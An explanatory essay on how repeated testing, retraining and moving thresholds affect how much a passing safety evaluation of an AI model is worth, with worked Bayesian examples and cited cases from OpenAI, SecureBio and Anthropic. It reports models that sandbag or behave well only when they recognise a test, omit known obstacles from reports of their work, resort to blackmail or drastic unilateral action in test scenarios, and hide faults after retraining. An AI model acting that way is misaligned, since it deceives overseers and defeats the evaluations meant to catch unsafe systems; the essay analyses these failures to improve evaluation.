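# Testing AI Models Until One Passes: Threshold Commitment and Selection Effects

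## What does it mean to test an AI model until it passes?

Companies that build large AI models test each new model before they release it. Some tests measure what the model can do, and others measure how it behaves, such as whether it refuses to help with a weapon or reports honestly on work it has done. If a model fails, the developer can rerun the test, change the model or train another, and repeat this until a version passes. Is that pass as good evidence as a pass on the first try? And does the developer keep the same standard when every week of delay costs it money?

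In one such sequence, SecureBio, an organisation that assesses how much AI models could help people misuse biology, received early access to OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 26 October 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help evade the screening of DNA synthesis orders. SecureBio ran it with OpenAI's separate biological filters off, so that the result depended only on the model's own tendency to refuse. An early variant refused 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio shared its preliminary findings on 30 October, OpenAI sent updated configurations on 6 November, and the updated variant refused 100%. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

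The failure was in one layer of protection. Variants with the full production safeguards refused every request. SecureBio still thought that layer was important, because a user might trick the filters or OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers.

A *candidate* is a model version being tested. Here the early variant was the first candidate and the updated one was the second. The *evaluator* is whoever runs the test or decides on its result. SecureBio and OpenAI shared this role, since SecureBio did the measuring and OpenAI decided what to release. The *pass threshold* is the result a candidate must reach to win approval, release or credit for a capability. Any sensible threshold for refusals is well above 2.1%, so it is fair to say that the early variant failed and the updated one passed.

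A candidate can pass without having the property the evaluator is looking for (a *false pass*) or fail despite having it (a *false fail*). Some of these errors happen by chance, because language models choose their words partly at random and may refuse a request one time and grant it the next. Suppose an evaluator wants models that refuse at least 98% of hazardous requests in the long run, sends each candidate 100 requests, and passes those that refuse 98 or more. If the requests are independent, a candidate with a true refusal rate of 95% will pass about 12% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99% will fail about 8% of the time.

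Longer tests shrink those errors, but they don't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes its evaluations as proxies, since nobody can place a model in every situation it might meet, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The direction of the error is hard to predict. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, though one might fear the opposite. The early variant also complicates SecureBio's count, because it sometimes swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and then went on helping. That is safer than plain compliance, but SecureBio pointed out that the help could still transfer to a harmful sequence.

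### Rerun, fresh draw, alteration

A *rerun* puts the same unchanged candidate through the test again. If the test conditions also stay the same, any difference in the result is luck. A rerun can be justified, for example when a server crashes halfway through, and an evaluator who pools the results of five runs has a longer and better test. Keeping only the run that passed doesn't improve the test, because the candidate with the 95% refusal rate gets a new 12% chance of passing each time without becoming any safer.

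In a *fresh draw*, the developer discards the failed candidate and trains a new one. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a clean example. A developer picks a training idea at random from a list and tests the model only after training is over. If the model fails, the developer discards it and picks another idea. The failure has no effect on how the next candidate turns out. This condition is hard to meet because engineers learn from failures, so many candidates that seem fresh are partly shaped by the previous candidate's test results.

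In an *alteration*, the developer keeps the failed candidate and changes it through further training, new instructions or a different boundary between what it answers and what it refuses. The updated GPT-6.2 variant is one example. In another, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models after it found that they resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) less well than before. A developer making such a change knows what the test penalised. The change may give the model the property it lacked or only improve its result, and the new score can look the same in both cases.

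For this reason it helps to know when the developer wrote each test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI updated it to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training. Nobody can have trained a model directly on a test that did not yet exist. OpenAI also warned in the update that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

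In a *resubmission*, the evaluator tests a new or altered candidate after an earlier one failed. Fresh draws and alterations count as resubmissions, but reruns do not, because the candidate is the same.

Much of this repeated testing happens without any formal failure. OpenAI tracks results on fixed sets of tests across model generations. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its behaviour, the company also monitors signs of misbehaviour from step to step to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. A candidate model may therefore have been measured many times before its "first" release test.

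### When the threshold moves instead

A candidate passes if its score *s* is at least the threshold *t*. Everything described so far changes *s*, but the evaluator can also turn a fail into a pass by lowering *t*. It may do this because it has learned that the old threshold was too strict or because the delay has become expensive. Outsiders can find it very hard to tell which reason applied.

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it reports its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI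 Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

In the passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI says the GPT-6.2 models perform about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but are more likely to omit known obstacles when they report on their work. That sounds much like one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may have the fault to a smaller degree and have met the same threshold, or OpenAI may have changed the threshold. To tell which, an outsider would need the scores of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests, along with the threshold OpenAI applied to each.

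### What a pass is for

So far "pass" has meant a result that supports release, but in a capability contest it means a result that supports the developer's claim that its model is highly capable. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. The developer wants the highest score it can get, and a false pass credits the model with a skill it does not have.

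Dangerous-capability tests reverse the incentive. They test whether a model could do serious harm, and a high score brings obligations, so a developer that wants to avoid the expense of meeting them has a reason to prefer a low score. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve developers and finds that nine set capability thresholds that trigger such obligations. Under OpenAI's policy, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

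One result can serve both purposes. The perfect ExploitBench score on the launch page also appears in the post where OpenAI set out the evidence on Astra's hacking abilities, and OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the test's answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent serious vulnerabilities. Astra did far better than its predecessor on that test too.

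SecureBio's DNA-screening test can also be read in two ways. As a safety test, it counts refusals, and more refusals are better. SecureBio also ran it on a version of the model without biological safeguards, to see how much the model could do if it tried. In that case, a lower score is more reassuring. This version scored 69.8%, while the equivalent version of GPT-6 Astra scored 72.8%.

A low score is reassuring only if the model did its best. Where a high score triggers safeguards, the main worry is that testing will miss a capability, which can happen without any repeated testing if the evaluator makes only a half-hearted attempt. Seven of the twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* say that developers intend to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. The model itself may also underperform. Thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some of its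 biological tests and held back, partly because one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements where OpenAI's own tests showed little progress. The suspicion is reasonable, but different tests can also disagree for more ordinary reasons.

### What one pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a pass should change our confidence that a candidate is safe. It requires the share of candidates that were safe to begin with and the chance that a safe or an unsafe candidate passes. The Alignment Forum post uses invented figures, not estimates of any real model or test: 10% of candidates are safe, 90% of the safe ones pass, and 10% of the unsafe ones pass. For 1,000 candidates, the results are as follows.

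| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Unsafe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Of the 180 candidates that pass, 90 are safe. One pass has raised the probability of safety from 10% to 50%. As a formula:

P(safe | pass) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability that a candidate is safe given that it passed. A fail is more decisive than a pass, because only 10 of the 820 candidates that fail, or about 1.2%, are safe.

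People often find the 50% surprisingly low for a test that is right nine times out of ten. "False pass rate" can mean either the share of unsafe candidates that pass, which is 10% here, or the share of passing candidates that are unsafe, which is 50% because unsafe candidates are nine times as common as safe ones. A developer that quotes only the first figure has not said how likely a passing candidate is to be unsafe.

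The same calculation is quicker in odds. The odds that a candidate is safe start at 1 to 9. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a result if the candidate has the property, divided by its probability if the candidate lacks it. For a pass, this is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Multiplying the starting odds by 9 gives 9 to 9, or even odds. This method separates the quality of the test, measured by the likelihood ratio, from the quality of the candidates, measured by the starting odds. If half of all candidates had been safe, a pass on the same test would have raised the probability of safety from 50% to 90%. If only 1% were safe and a safe candidate were only twice as likely to pass as an unsafe one, a pass would raise it to about 2%, so the test would hardly be worth running.

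The 50% figure applies to a candidate drawn from this pool and tested once. How earlier failures affect it depends on whether the evaluator then reran the test, drew a new candidate or altered the failed one. The figure also depends on the threshold. Suppose the evaluator lowers the threshold without announcing it, so that 95% of safe candidates pass and 40% of unsafe ones do. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 2.4, and a candidate that passes now has a 21% chance of being safe, though anyone unaware of the change will still believe the chance is 50%.

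Anyone who relies on a pass therefore relies on the developer's *commitment*, its ability to fix a rule in advance and follow it even if breaking it later looks better. A developer that announces a threshold is committed to it only if it will still hold back a model that falls short when the release date arrives.

That is a lot to ask when the evaluator is also the developer, as it often is. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes twelve policies, all written by developers and all with provisions for their own revision. A failed test also hurts the developer. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and its rival Anthropic was, as Bloomberg notes, days away from its stock market debut. Developers do sometimes fail their own models under such pressure, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1. But the same company decides how many candidates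 to train, how often to test them, which results to publish and where to set the threshold. An outside evaluator takes over only some of these decisions. SecureBio kept control of its own methods, while OpenAI supplied the variants and chose the release date.

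## How much is a pass worth when failures came before it?

In the worked example, one candidate in ten is safe, 90% of safe candidates pass and 10% of unsafe ones do. A candidate that passes its only test has a 50% chance of being safe. Suppose now that some failures came before the pass. Their effect depends on whether the evaluator kept rerunning the test on one candidate or tested a fresh candidate each time. (Neither calculation covers a repaired candidate such as the updated GPT-6.2 variant.)

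### Rerunning the same candidate

Let *a* be the chance that an unsafe candidate passes a single run, so that it fails with probability 1 − *a*. Assume that the runs err independently, meaning that luck in one run has no bearing on luck in the next. The candidate then fails all of *k* runs with probability (1 − *a*)^*k*, and the chance that it passes at least once is

P(an unsafe candidate passes within *k* runs) = 1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*

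With *a* = 0.1 and ten runs, an unsafe candidate's chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A safe candidate's chance rises much less, from 90% with one run to almost 100% with ten. The likelihood ratio therefore falls from 9 to about 1 / 0.65, or 1.5. The starting odds of 1 to 9 become 1.5 to 9, so the probability that the candidate is safe is about 15%.

| Runs allowed | Chance that an unsafe candidate passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Chance that a passing candidate is safe |
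|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 5.2 | 37% |
| 3 | 27% | 3.7 | 29% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.4 | 21% |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 | 15% |
| 20 | 88% | 1.1 | 11% |

The last column gives the correct figure for someone who knows how many runs the evaluator allowed but not how many it used. Someone who sees only the pass and assumes it was the first attempt will still believe the figure is 50%. A similar problem arises when an evaluator keeps checking results as they accumulate and stops once they look good.

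Now suppose the record shows two failures and then a pass on the third run. A safe candidate produces that sequence with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, and an unsafe one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. The likelihood ratio is 1/9, so the odds of safety fall to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1%. In this example a pass cancels exactly one failure, so the three runs together provide the same evidence as a single failure.

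The 1% here applies only to candidates that pass on the third run, while the table's 29% for three runs is an average over candidates that pass on any of the three. Of 1,000 candidates allowed up to three runs, about 344 pass. On the first run 180 pass, and 90 of those are safe. On the second run 90 pass, of which 9 are safe, and on the third about 74 pass, of which roughly one is safe. A reader who doesn't know how many failures came before a pass can't tell which of these groups the candidate belongs to.

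Rerunning is harmless if the evaluator keeps every result. If the errors are independent, eight passes and two failures in ten planned runs have a combined likelihood ratio of 9^6, or more than 500,000. That is far better evidence than one pass in one run.

It also helps to record the number of harmful answers in each run, not just whether the model passed, because a pass doesn't always cancel a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a test of 520 prompts meant to distinguish a model that gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time from one that gives them 0.05% of the time. On Kaur's figures, a run with no harmful answers is about 1.3 times as probable at the lower rate as at the higher one, and a run with exactly one is about 0.65 times as probable. If the evaluator sees one harmful answer, reruns the test and gets none, the two runs together still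 slightly favor the higher rate. But if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a single harmful answer in 520 is evidence for the lower rate, since the more harmful model would average about five.

### When errors repeat

At the other extreme, errors repeat exactly. The 10% of unsafe candidates that pass once would pass every time, and the other 90% would never pass. Ten runs then give the same result as one, so the likelihood ratio stays at 9 and the probability of safety at 50%. Reruns don't weaken the evidence from a pass, but ten passes in a row are no stronger evidence than one. A candidate could not fail twice and then pass, so a record like that shows that at least some of the error is random.

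Real tests fall between the two extremes. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents, AI models that operate software by themselves, on office work. On one expense-reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on its first run and 0.10 on its third, while a Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. A third model, Doubao, scored 0.10 every time, which *SaaS-Bench* treats as a sign of a persistent fault. That may be right, but three runs are weak evidence, because a model with a one-in-three chance of a good run would have three bad ones about 30% of the time.

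Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts (pass@5). If it had solved the same tasks every time, its pass@5 would also have been 34.4%. If it had had an independent 34.4% chance of solving each task on every attempt, its pass@5 would have been about 88%. The agent solved 15.5% of the tasks on all five attempts (pass^5), compared with the roughly 0.5% expected from equal independent chances.

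The gap arises because tasks differ in difficulty. The agent solves some almost every time and others almost never, so extra attempts change little. Unsafe candidates probably differ too, with some nearly certain to pass a given test and others nearly certain to fail it. The formula applies to each candidate's own *a*, and using the average *a* for a mixed group overstates how many will eventually pass. The 65% for ten runs is therefore best read as an upper limit.

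Scores on a whole test also vary less than results on single tasks. Across the configurations Bjarnason and colleagues tried, the best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent averaged 23.9%, with runs from 21.4% to 26.4%. At least one of its ten runs would have cleared a pass threshold of 26%, but none would have cleared 30%. Rerunning therefore mostly helps candidates already close to the threshold.

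The researchers tried to remove the luck by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. The scores still varied from run to run, partly because of tiny differences in how the hardware does arithmetic. A difference of a word or two early in a run can lead an agent to take a different path to a solution.

A rerun also leaves some kinds of luck unchanged. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from a model giving different answers to the same question and noise from the choice of questions. Rerunning the same questions changes only the noise in the answers. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and each gives the same answers every time. Every rerun will favour the second model by two points, although another equally good set of 100 questions could easily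 reverse the order. When Wang compared pairs of models, the noise in the answers was usually larger, which suggests that rerunning a capability test does give a candidate a good deal of new luck. If the test measures the wrong thing, every rerun will also repeat that error.

The most direct evidence for safety tests comes from *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), which tested four small models on 876 harmful requests under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed (the number that starts off the random choices). An AI judge labelled each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 combinations. At temperature zero, the label still changed across five seeds for 5% to 12% of requests, though some of those changes came from the judge.

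The unstable requests were concentrated in certain topics. In the model that Larsen studied most closely, 89% of copyright-related requests were unstable and none of the self-harm requests were. Rerunning a refusal test will therefore change the result mainly through requests where the model's boundary is unclear. These models were much smaller than those leading developers now release, so the percentages may not carry over.

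Independence matters just as much when every result is a pass. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) sets out a deliberately naive argument for safety. If a misaligned AI, meaning one with harmful aims, had an independent 1% chance of misbehaving on each task, and the odds of misalignment started out even, about a thousand clean tests would reduce those odds to less than 1 in 20,000. But an AI that recognises tests can behave well in all of them, so the thousand passes would share a single cause. Kaur makes a related point using information theory: if the model adopts one strategy when it infers that it is under test, all the results together can provide no more information than that strategy does. If every misaligned AI chose to behave well in tests, a thousand passes would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the odds unchanged.

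### Drawing fresh candidates

The Alignment Forum post that supplied the 10%, 90% and 10% figures argues that a developer avoids the rerun problem by discarding every failure and drawing a new candidate. According to the post, the first candidate to pass then has a 50% chance of being safe, however many attempts it took.

This follows from the assumption that the draws are independent. Each new candidate has a 9% chance of being safe and passing, a 9% chance of being unsafe and passing, and an 82% chance of failing. For the first pass to come on attempt *n*, the previous *n* − 1 candidates must all have failed:

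P(first pass on attempt *n*, and safe) = 0.82^(*n* − 1) × 0.09

P(first pass on attempt *n*, and unsafe) = 0.82^(*n* − 1) × 0.09

The factor for the failures is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and half of the passing candidates are safe whatever *n* is. The failures belong to other candidates and carry no information about this one. Several failures before a pass are also not unusual, since a developer following this procedure needs 5.6 candidates on average to get a pass, and the first five all fail about 37% of the time.

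The post compares testing different models until one passes to stopping strangers in the street until one can translate a sentence into French. The earlier strangers' failures have no bearing on whether the one who succeeded really speaks French. Rerunning the same model is more like letting one stranger guess repeatedly.

When each candidate is a fresh draw, a pass is worth the same however many candidates failed before it. If 1% of candidates are safe and the likelihood ratio is 2, a case the post calls bleak, a candidate that passes has about a 2% chance of being safe, whether it was the first tested or the hundredth. Drawing more candidates will eventually produce a pass, but it won't fix a weak test or a poor supply of candidates.

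A better remedy is to give each candidate several different tests. The post suggests that a few decent independent detectors could be as useful as one very good one. Seven independent tests with a likelihood ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 128, so passing all seven raises a candidate's probability of being safe from 1% to 56%. This is expensive, though, because if each test passes 90% of safe candidates and 45% of unsafe ones, only about one candidate in 118 will pass all seven. A reply to the post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, considers a scenario in which training runs cost $10 billion each and an organisation might discard several before giving up on the approach.

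### When candidates share their fate

The assumption of independent draws is also the easiest part of the argument to challenge. In a comment on the post, David Matolcsi objected that training ideas are unlikely to have independent 10% chances of working, because many will work if alignment (giving an AI the aims its developers intend) is easy and almost none will if it is hard. The post's author agreed that testing matters most when some ideas work and others don't, but doubted that every idea would work even if alignment is easy.

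*when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* takes the objection further and calls the independence assumption "very unrealistic". Successive training runs may differ in only a few settings, and even ideas that look very different often come from the same people, with the same gaps in understanding. A failure doesn't change how good the remaining ideas are, but if the test is any good, every recorded failure should lower an observer's estimate of the share of candidates that are safe.

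Some indirect evidence suggests that models share their faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% for random guesses. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same base architecture. In a second set of results, two closely related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong.

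The study used exam questions, so it doesn't show that models share safety failures to the same degree. Still, one developer's successive candidates usually have far more in common than two models picked from a public leaderboard, so their safety faults are unlikely to be independent.

Suppose a developer's pool of candidates is equally likely to be good, with 50% of them safe, or bad, with 1% safe, and the developer doesn't know which. The test is the same as before. In the good pool, half of all candidates pass, and 90% of those are safe. In the bad pool, about 11% pass, and only 8% of those are safe.

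If the first candidate passes, it probably came from the good pool, where passes are much more common. The probability that it did rises from 50% to 82%, and the candidate has about a 75% chance of being safe. Suppose instead that five candidates fail before the sixth passes. Five failures in a row happen about 3% of the time in the good pool and 56% of the time in the bad one, so the probability that the candidates come from the good pool falls to about 5%. The pass then raises it to only 20%, and the sixth candidate has about a 25% chance of being safe.

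| Failed candidates before the pass | Chance that the passing candidate is safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 45% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 10 | 9% |

If five candidates fail and the sixth passes, that pass is worth less than a pass by the first candidate tested, even though each took the test only once. The five failures suggest that good candidates are less common in the pool.

That evidence is lost if the developer reports only the pass. A reader who assumes that the first candidate passed will estimate 75%. A reader who knows that the developer would have kept testing until something passed, but not how many candidates failed, should estimate about 49%. Only a reader who knows about all five failures can arrive at 25%. If the candidates were independent draws from a pool of known quality, all three readers would reach the same estimate.

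How much a pass is worth after earlier failures depends on what the evaluator repeated, whether the draws were independent, and whether the failures were counted. Repetition alone does not make the pass worthless. In the original example, after five failures and then a pass, the candidate that passed still has a 50% probability of being safe if each test used a new, independently drawn candidate. If all six tests were independent runs on the same candidate, the probability is about 1 in 59,000.

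Earlier failures can make a pass more convincing if the main doubt is about the test. In the earlier pool, 10% of candidates are safe. Suppose there is also a 50% chance that the test is useless and passes 90% of candidates regardless of safety. If the first candidate passes, it has only a 17% chance of being safe, because a useless test would probably have passed it too. If one candidate fails and the next passes, the one that passes has a 35% chance of being safe. After five failures, the chance rises to 50%, because a useless test would fail five candidates in a row only once in 100,000 tries. In practice, a string of failures is evidence both that the candidates are poor and that the test can detect unsafe ones. Whether the failures make a later pass more or less convincing depends on whether the test or the candidates were in more doubt at the start.

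## What if the model is retrained to fix the failure and tested again?

A developer whose model fails a test usually retrains it, because training a new one costs far more. Retraining can remove the bad tendency altogether, or it can remove only the behaviour that the test detects and leave the tendency in place elsewhere. For example, a model that gave dangerous answers to 100 test questions could pass the retest by learning to refuse dangerous requests in general, or by learning to refuse only those 100 questions and others much like them.

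According to *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, the Alignment Forum post behind the standard example, an unsafe model will learn to hide its misalignment if the developer trains it with a penalty for failing the test. This prediction relies on the assumption that a small change to the internal numbers of any unsafe model that fails would produce an unsafe model that passes. Training works by small changes, and once the model passes, no penalty remains to drive further ones. The chance that the model is safe would then stay at about 10%, the same as without the test. The post presents this as a judgement about how training behaves, not as a mathematical result. In the post's French example, the penalty is like a poster offering £1,000,000 for the translation, which leads passers-by who speak no French to look it up.

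### How many repairs must be cures?

Of 100 candidates in the standard case, nine safe and nine unsafe ones pass, while one safe and 81 unsafe ones fail. The developer retrains all 82 failures until they pass. Assume that retraining does no harm to the one safe candidate that failed by mistake, and let *c* be the share of the 81 failing unsafe candidates that it cures. All 100 candidates end up passing, and 10 + 81*c* of them are safe:

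P(safe | pass) = 0.10 + 0.81*c*

| Failing unsafe candidates cured | Safe, among all 100 passes | Safe, among the 82 repaired candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% |
| One third (27) | 37% | 34% |
| About half (40) | 50% | 50% |
| All (81) | 91% | 100% |

Discarding every failure and drawing fresh candidates would give 50%. Repair matches that if it cures 40 of the 81. If it cures fewer, a pass would be more trustworthy if the developer discarded the failures instead, although only 18 of the 100 candidates would be left. A developer that can pay for only one or two full training runs may not have that choice.

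The last column applies when the reader knows that the candidate failed before its repair. If repairs never work, such a candidate has about a 1% chance of being safe, because the first failure is still strong evidence that it is unsafe. If repairs always work, a repaired candidate is more likely to be safe than one that passed the first time, because the nine unsafe candidates that passed the first test were never repaired.

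The value of *c* depends on whether a cure is easier to find than a disguise. Suppose each round of retraining cures an unsafe candidate with probability *q*, conceals its fault with probability *r*, and otherwise leaves it failing. To keep things simple, suppose too that every cured candidate passes. The developer continues until the candidate passes, so

*c* = *q* / (*q* + *r*)

If a round cures 10% of the time and conceals 20% of the time, a third of the failing unsafe candidates end up cured, which gives the 37% in the table. More rounds produce more passes, but the mix of cured and concealed failures is the same after two rounds or twenty, as long as *q* and *r* stay the same. Those rates may change, though. A developer that tries deep fixes first and turns to narrow patches as the release date approaches will conceal more failures in the later rounds.

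A narrow test makes *r* large, since a model can learn to handle a fixed list of questions without learning much else. A test that checks for the same fault in many different ways is harder to pass while still having the fault.

### Repairs that hid the fault

Some of the clearest evidence that retraining can hide a failure comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained further on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. For example, training on insecure code can produce a model that praises Nazis or gives dangerous medical advice. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained two OpenAI models on insecure code and then tried to repair them with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The retrained models could look well behaved on the standard questions, but they still gave misaligned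 answers when the prompt contained cues from the coding data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

A related experiment mixed the good and bad examples in a single round of training. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions and 22.3% of the time when the instructions asked for a Python string. GPT-4.1 gave them less than 2.1% of the time on the standard questions and 31.2% of the time with the Python string instructions.

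Nobody in these experiments trained the models against the standard questions. Training on ordinary good examples was enough to produce models that passed and kept the fault, so a fault can be hidden even if the developer doesn't game the test and the model doesn't set out to deceive. Dubiński and colleagues report that such repairs also reduce misbehaviour when the cues are present, without eliminating it. They describe their experiments as small-scale and artificial, and a developer's own training mixes far more data from more sources.

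Instead of training the model further, a developer can also go back to an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on insecure code and saved about eight checkpoints in each run. Seven runs ended in emergent misalignment. For each of these, they looked for the latest checkpoint that was not significantly worse than the same model trained on secure code. In five of the seven runs, that checkpoint had learned at least 90% of the coding task, and in the other two it had learned 75% and 87%.

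Choosing among eight existing checkpoints is much less likely than training against a test to yield a model with a hidden fault, but it still can. Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts on early checkpoints of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B that had passed the same test. The DeepSeek checkpoint held up about as well as the version trained on secure code, as one would expect of a model without the fault. The Qwen checkpoint behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

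### The dispute over Claude 4

A similar worry led to an argument in 2025, after Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on how it tested a model, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The card was the company's first to include a detailed alignment assessment. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist read it as describing a loop in which Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model and used the results to guide training. On this reading, the implicit stopping rule was to continue until a snapshot passed enough of the evaluations and then release it.

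Any model released under such a rule will have passed the tests, even if it is a bad model. Nostalgebraist described two bad models that would pass: one that recognises tests and behaves well in them, and one that has learned to behave well in the cases the evaluations cover but in few others. The released checkpoint might also be a "lucky roll", the first version to pass this set of tests by chance, with the same tendency as the other versions to fail similar ones. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early checkpoint and advised against deploying it, but did not test the version that Anthropic released.

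Two of the assessment's co-authors replied. The first said that Anthropic had not iterated very hard against it. If so, the lucky-roll objection is much weaker, since a few rounds offer few chances to pass by luck. But outsiders had no count of the rounds to check this against, and memory is less reliable than a count. The same co-author first wrote that Anthropic had made no attempt to reduce the model's worrying tendency to take drastic action on its own initiative, then retracted this because there had been some mitigation.

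The first co-author also said that the assessment relied mostly on adaptive testing, in which people and automated tools search for new inputs that make the model misbehave. A model can't pass that kind of test by learning a fixed list of cases. The co-author conceded that the same problem arises with search methods, because a developer could still iterate until its best ones find nothing. In the notation above, adaptive testing lowers *r* without bringing it to zero.

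For some behaviours, Anthropic had chosen not to attempt a targeted repair. The model sometimes resorted to blackmail in test scenarios, and the co-author explained that the team didn't understand why. The only direct fix was to train on examples just like the test, which the team considered too narrow. This is a good answer to the charge of concealment, but it meant releasing a model with a known fault. The co-author accepted that nostalgebraist's description fit more mundane behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests.

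The second co-author said that when the team had used a lot of information from one evaluation in training, it gave more weight to others. This directly addresses the central complaint, but the separation was incomplete, and the team had not reserved any evaluation for the end. This co-author also thought that testing many snapshots had been informative, since a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point during development. That is a fair point, but it holds only if the evaluator keeps the early failures and weighs them alongside the last result.

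According to the same reply, the team continued until it was reasonably confident that no remaining issue was serious enough to justify delaying the launch, which is a different stopping rule from the one nostalgebraist had inferred. This rule is more sensible than counting passes, and it also makes the standard depend partly on the downsides of delay.

Finally, both co-authors said that the assessment was not a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. This answers anyone who took the assessment for proof of safety, but it also concedes that passing could not justify a release. The first co-author thought a safety case for Claude Opus 4 would rest mainly on the model's limited ability to cause a catastrophe. The co-author agreed with nostalgebraist that this argument will stop working once models are capable enough to do serious damage or hide their aims.

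A system card could settle part of such a dispute by stating which evaluations the developer used during training, as OpenAI partly did in its update to the GPT-6 Astra card. Readers would also want to know how often the developer looked at each evaluation that existed before training ended, and whether it changed the model in response.

### Held-out tests for repaired models

Nostalgebraist wanted evaluations that play no part in training and run only on the final checkpoint. Such an evaluation is a *held-out test*, meaning that nobody used its results to train, repair or choose the candidate. To see its value, suppose all 100 candidates in the example are repaired and then take a second test with the same error rates as the first. Suppose also that a disguise learned for the first test doesn't help a candidate pass the second.

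If the repairs fixed nothing, nine safe and nine unsafe candidates pass the second test, so the chance that a passing candidate is safe is again 50%. If they fixed a third of the failing unsafe candidates, about 33 safe and six unsafe ones pass, and that chance rises from 37% to 84%. But if the disguise works on both tests, the second adds no information. A held-out test therefore needs to differ from the original in more than its wording.

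In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try hundreds of repairs. For each of ten faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, received a score on three to five public benchmarks, and tried again. The agents knew which benchmarks they were working on but never saw the test questions.

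The score measured how much of the original model's gap to a perfect result the repair closed. For example, a model that went from 40% to 70% closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that gained nothing on one benchmark scored zero overall. The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

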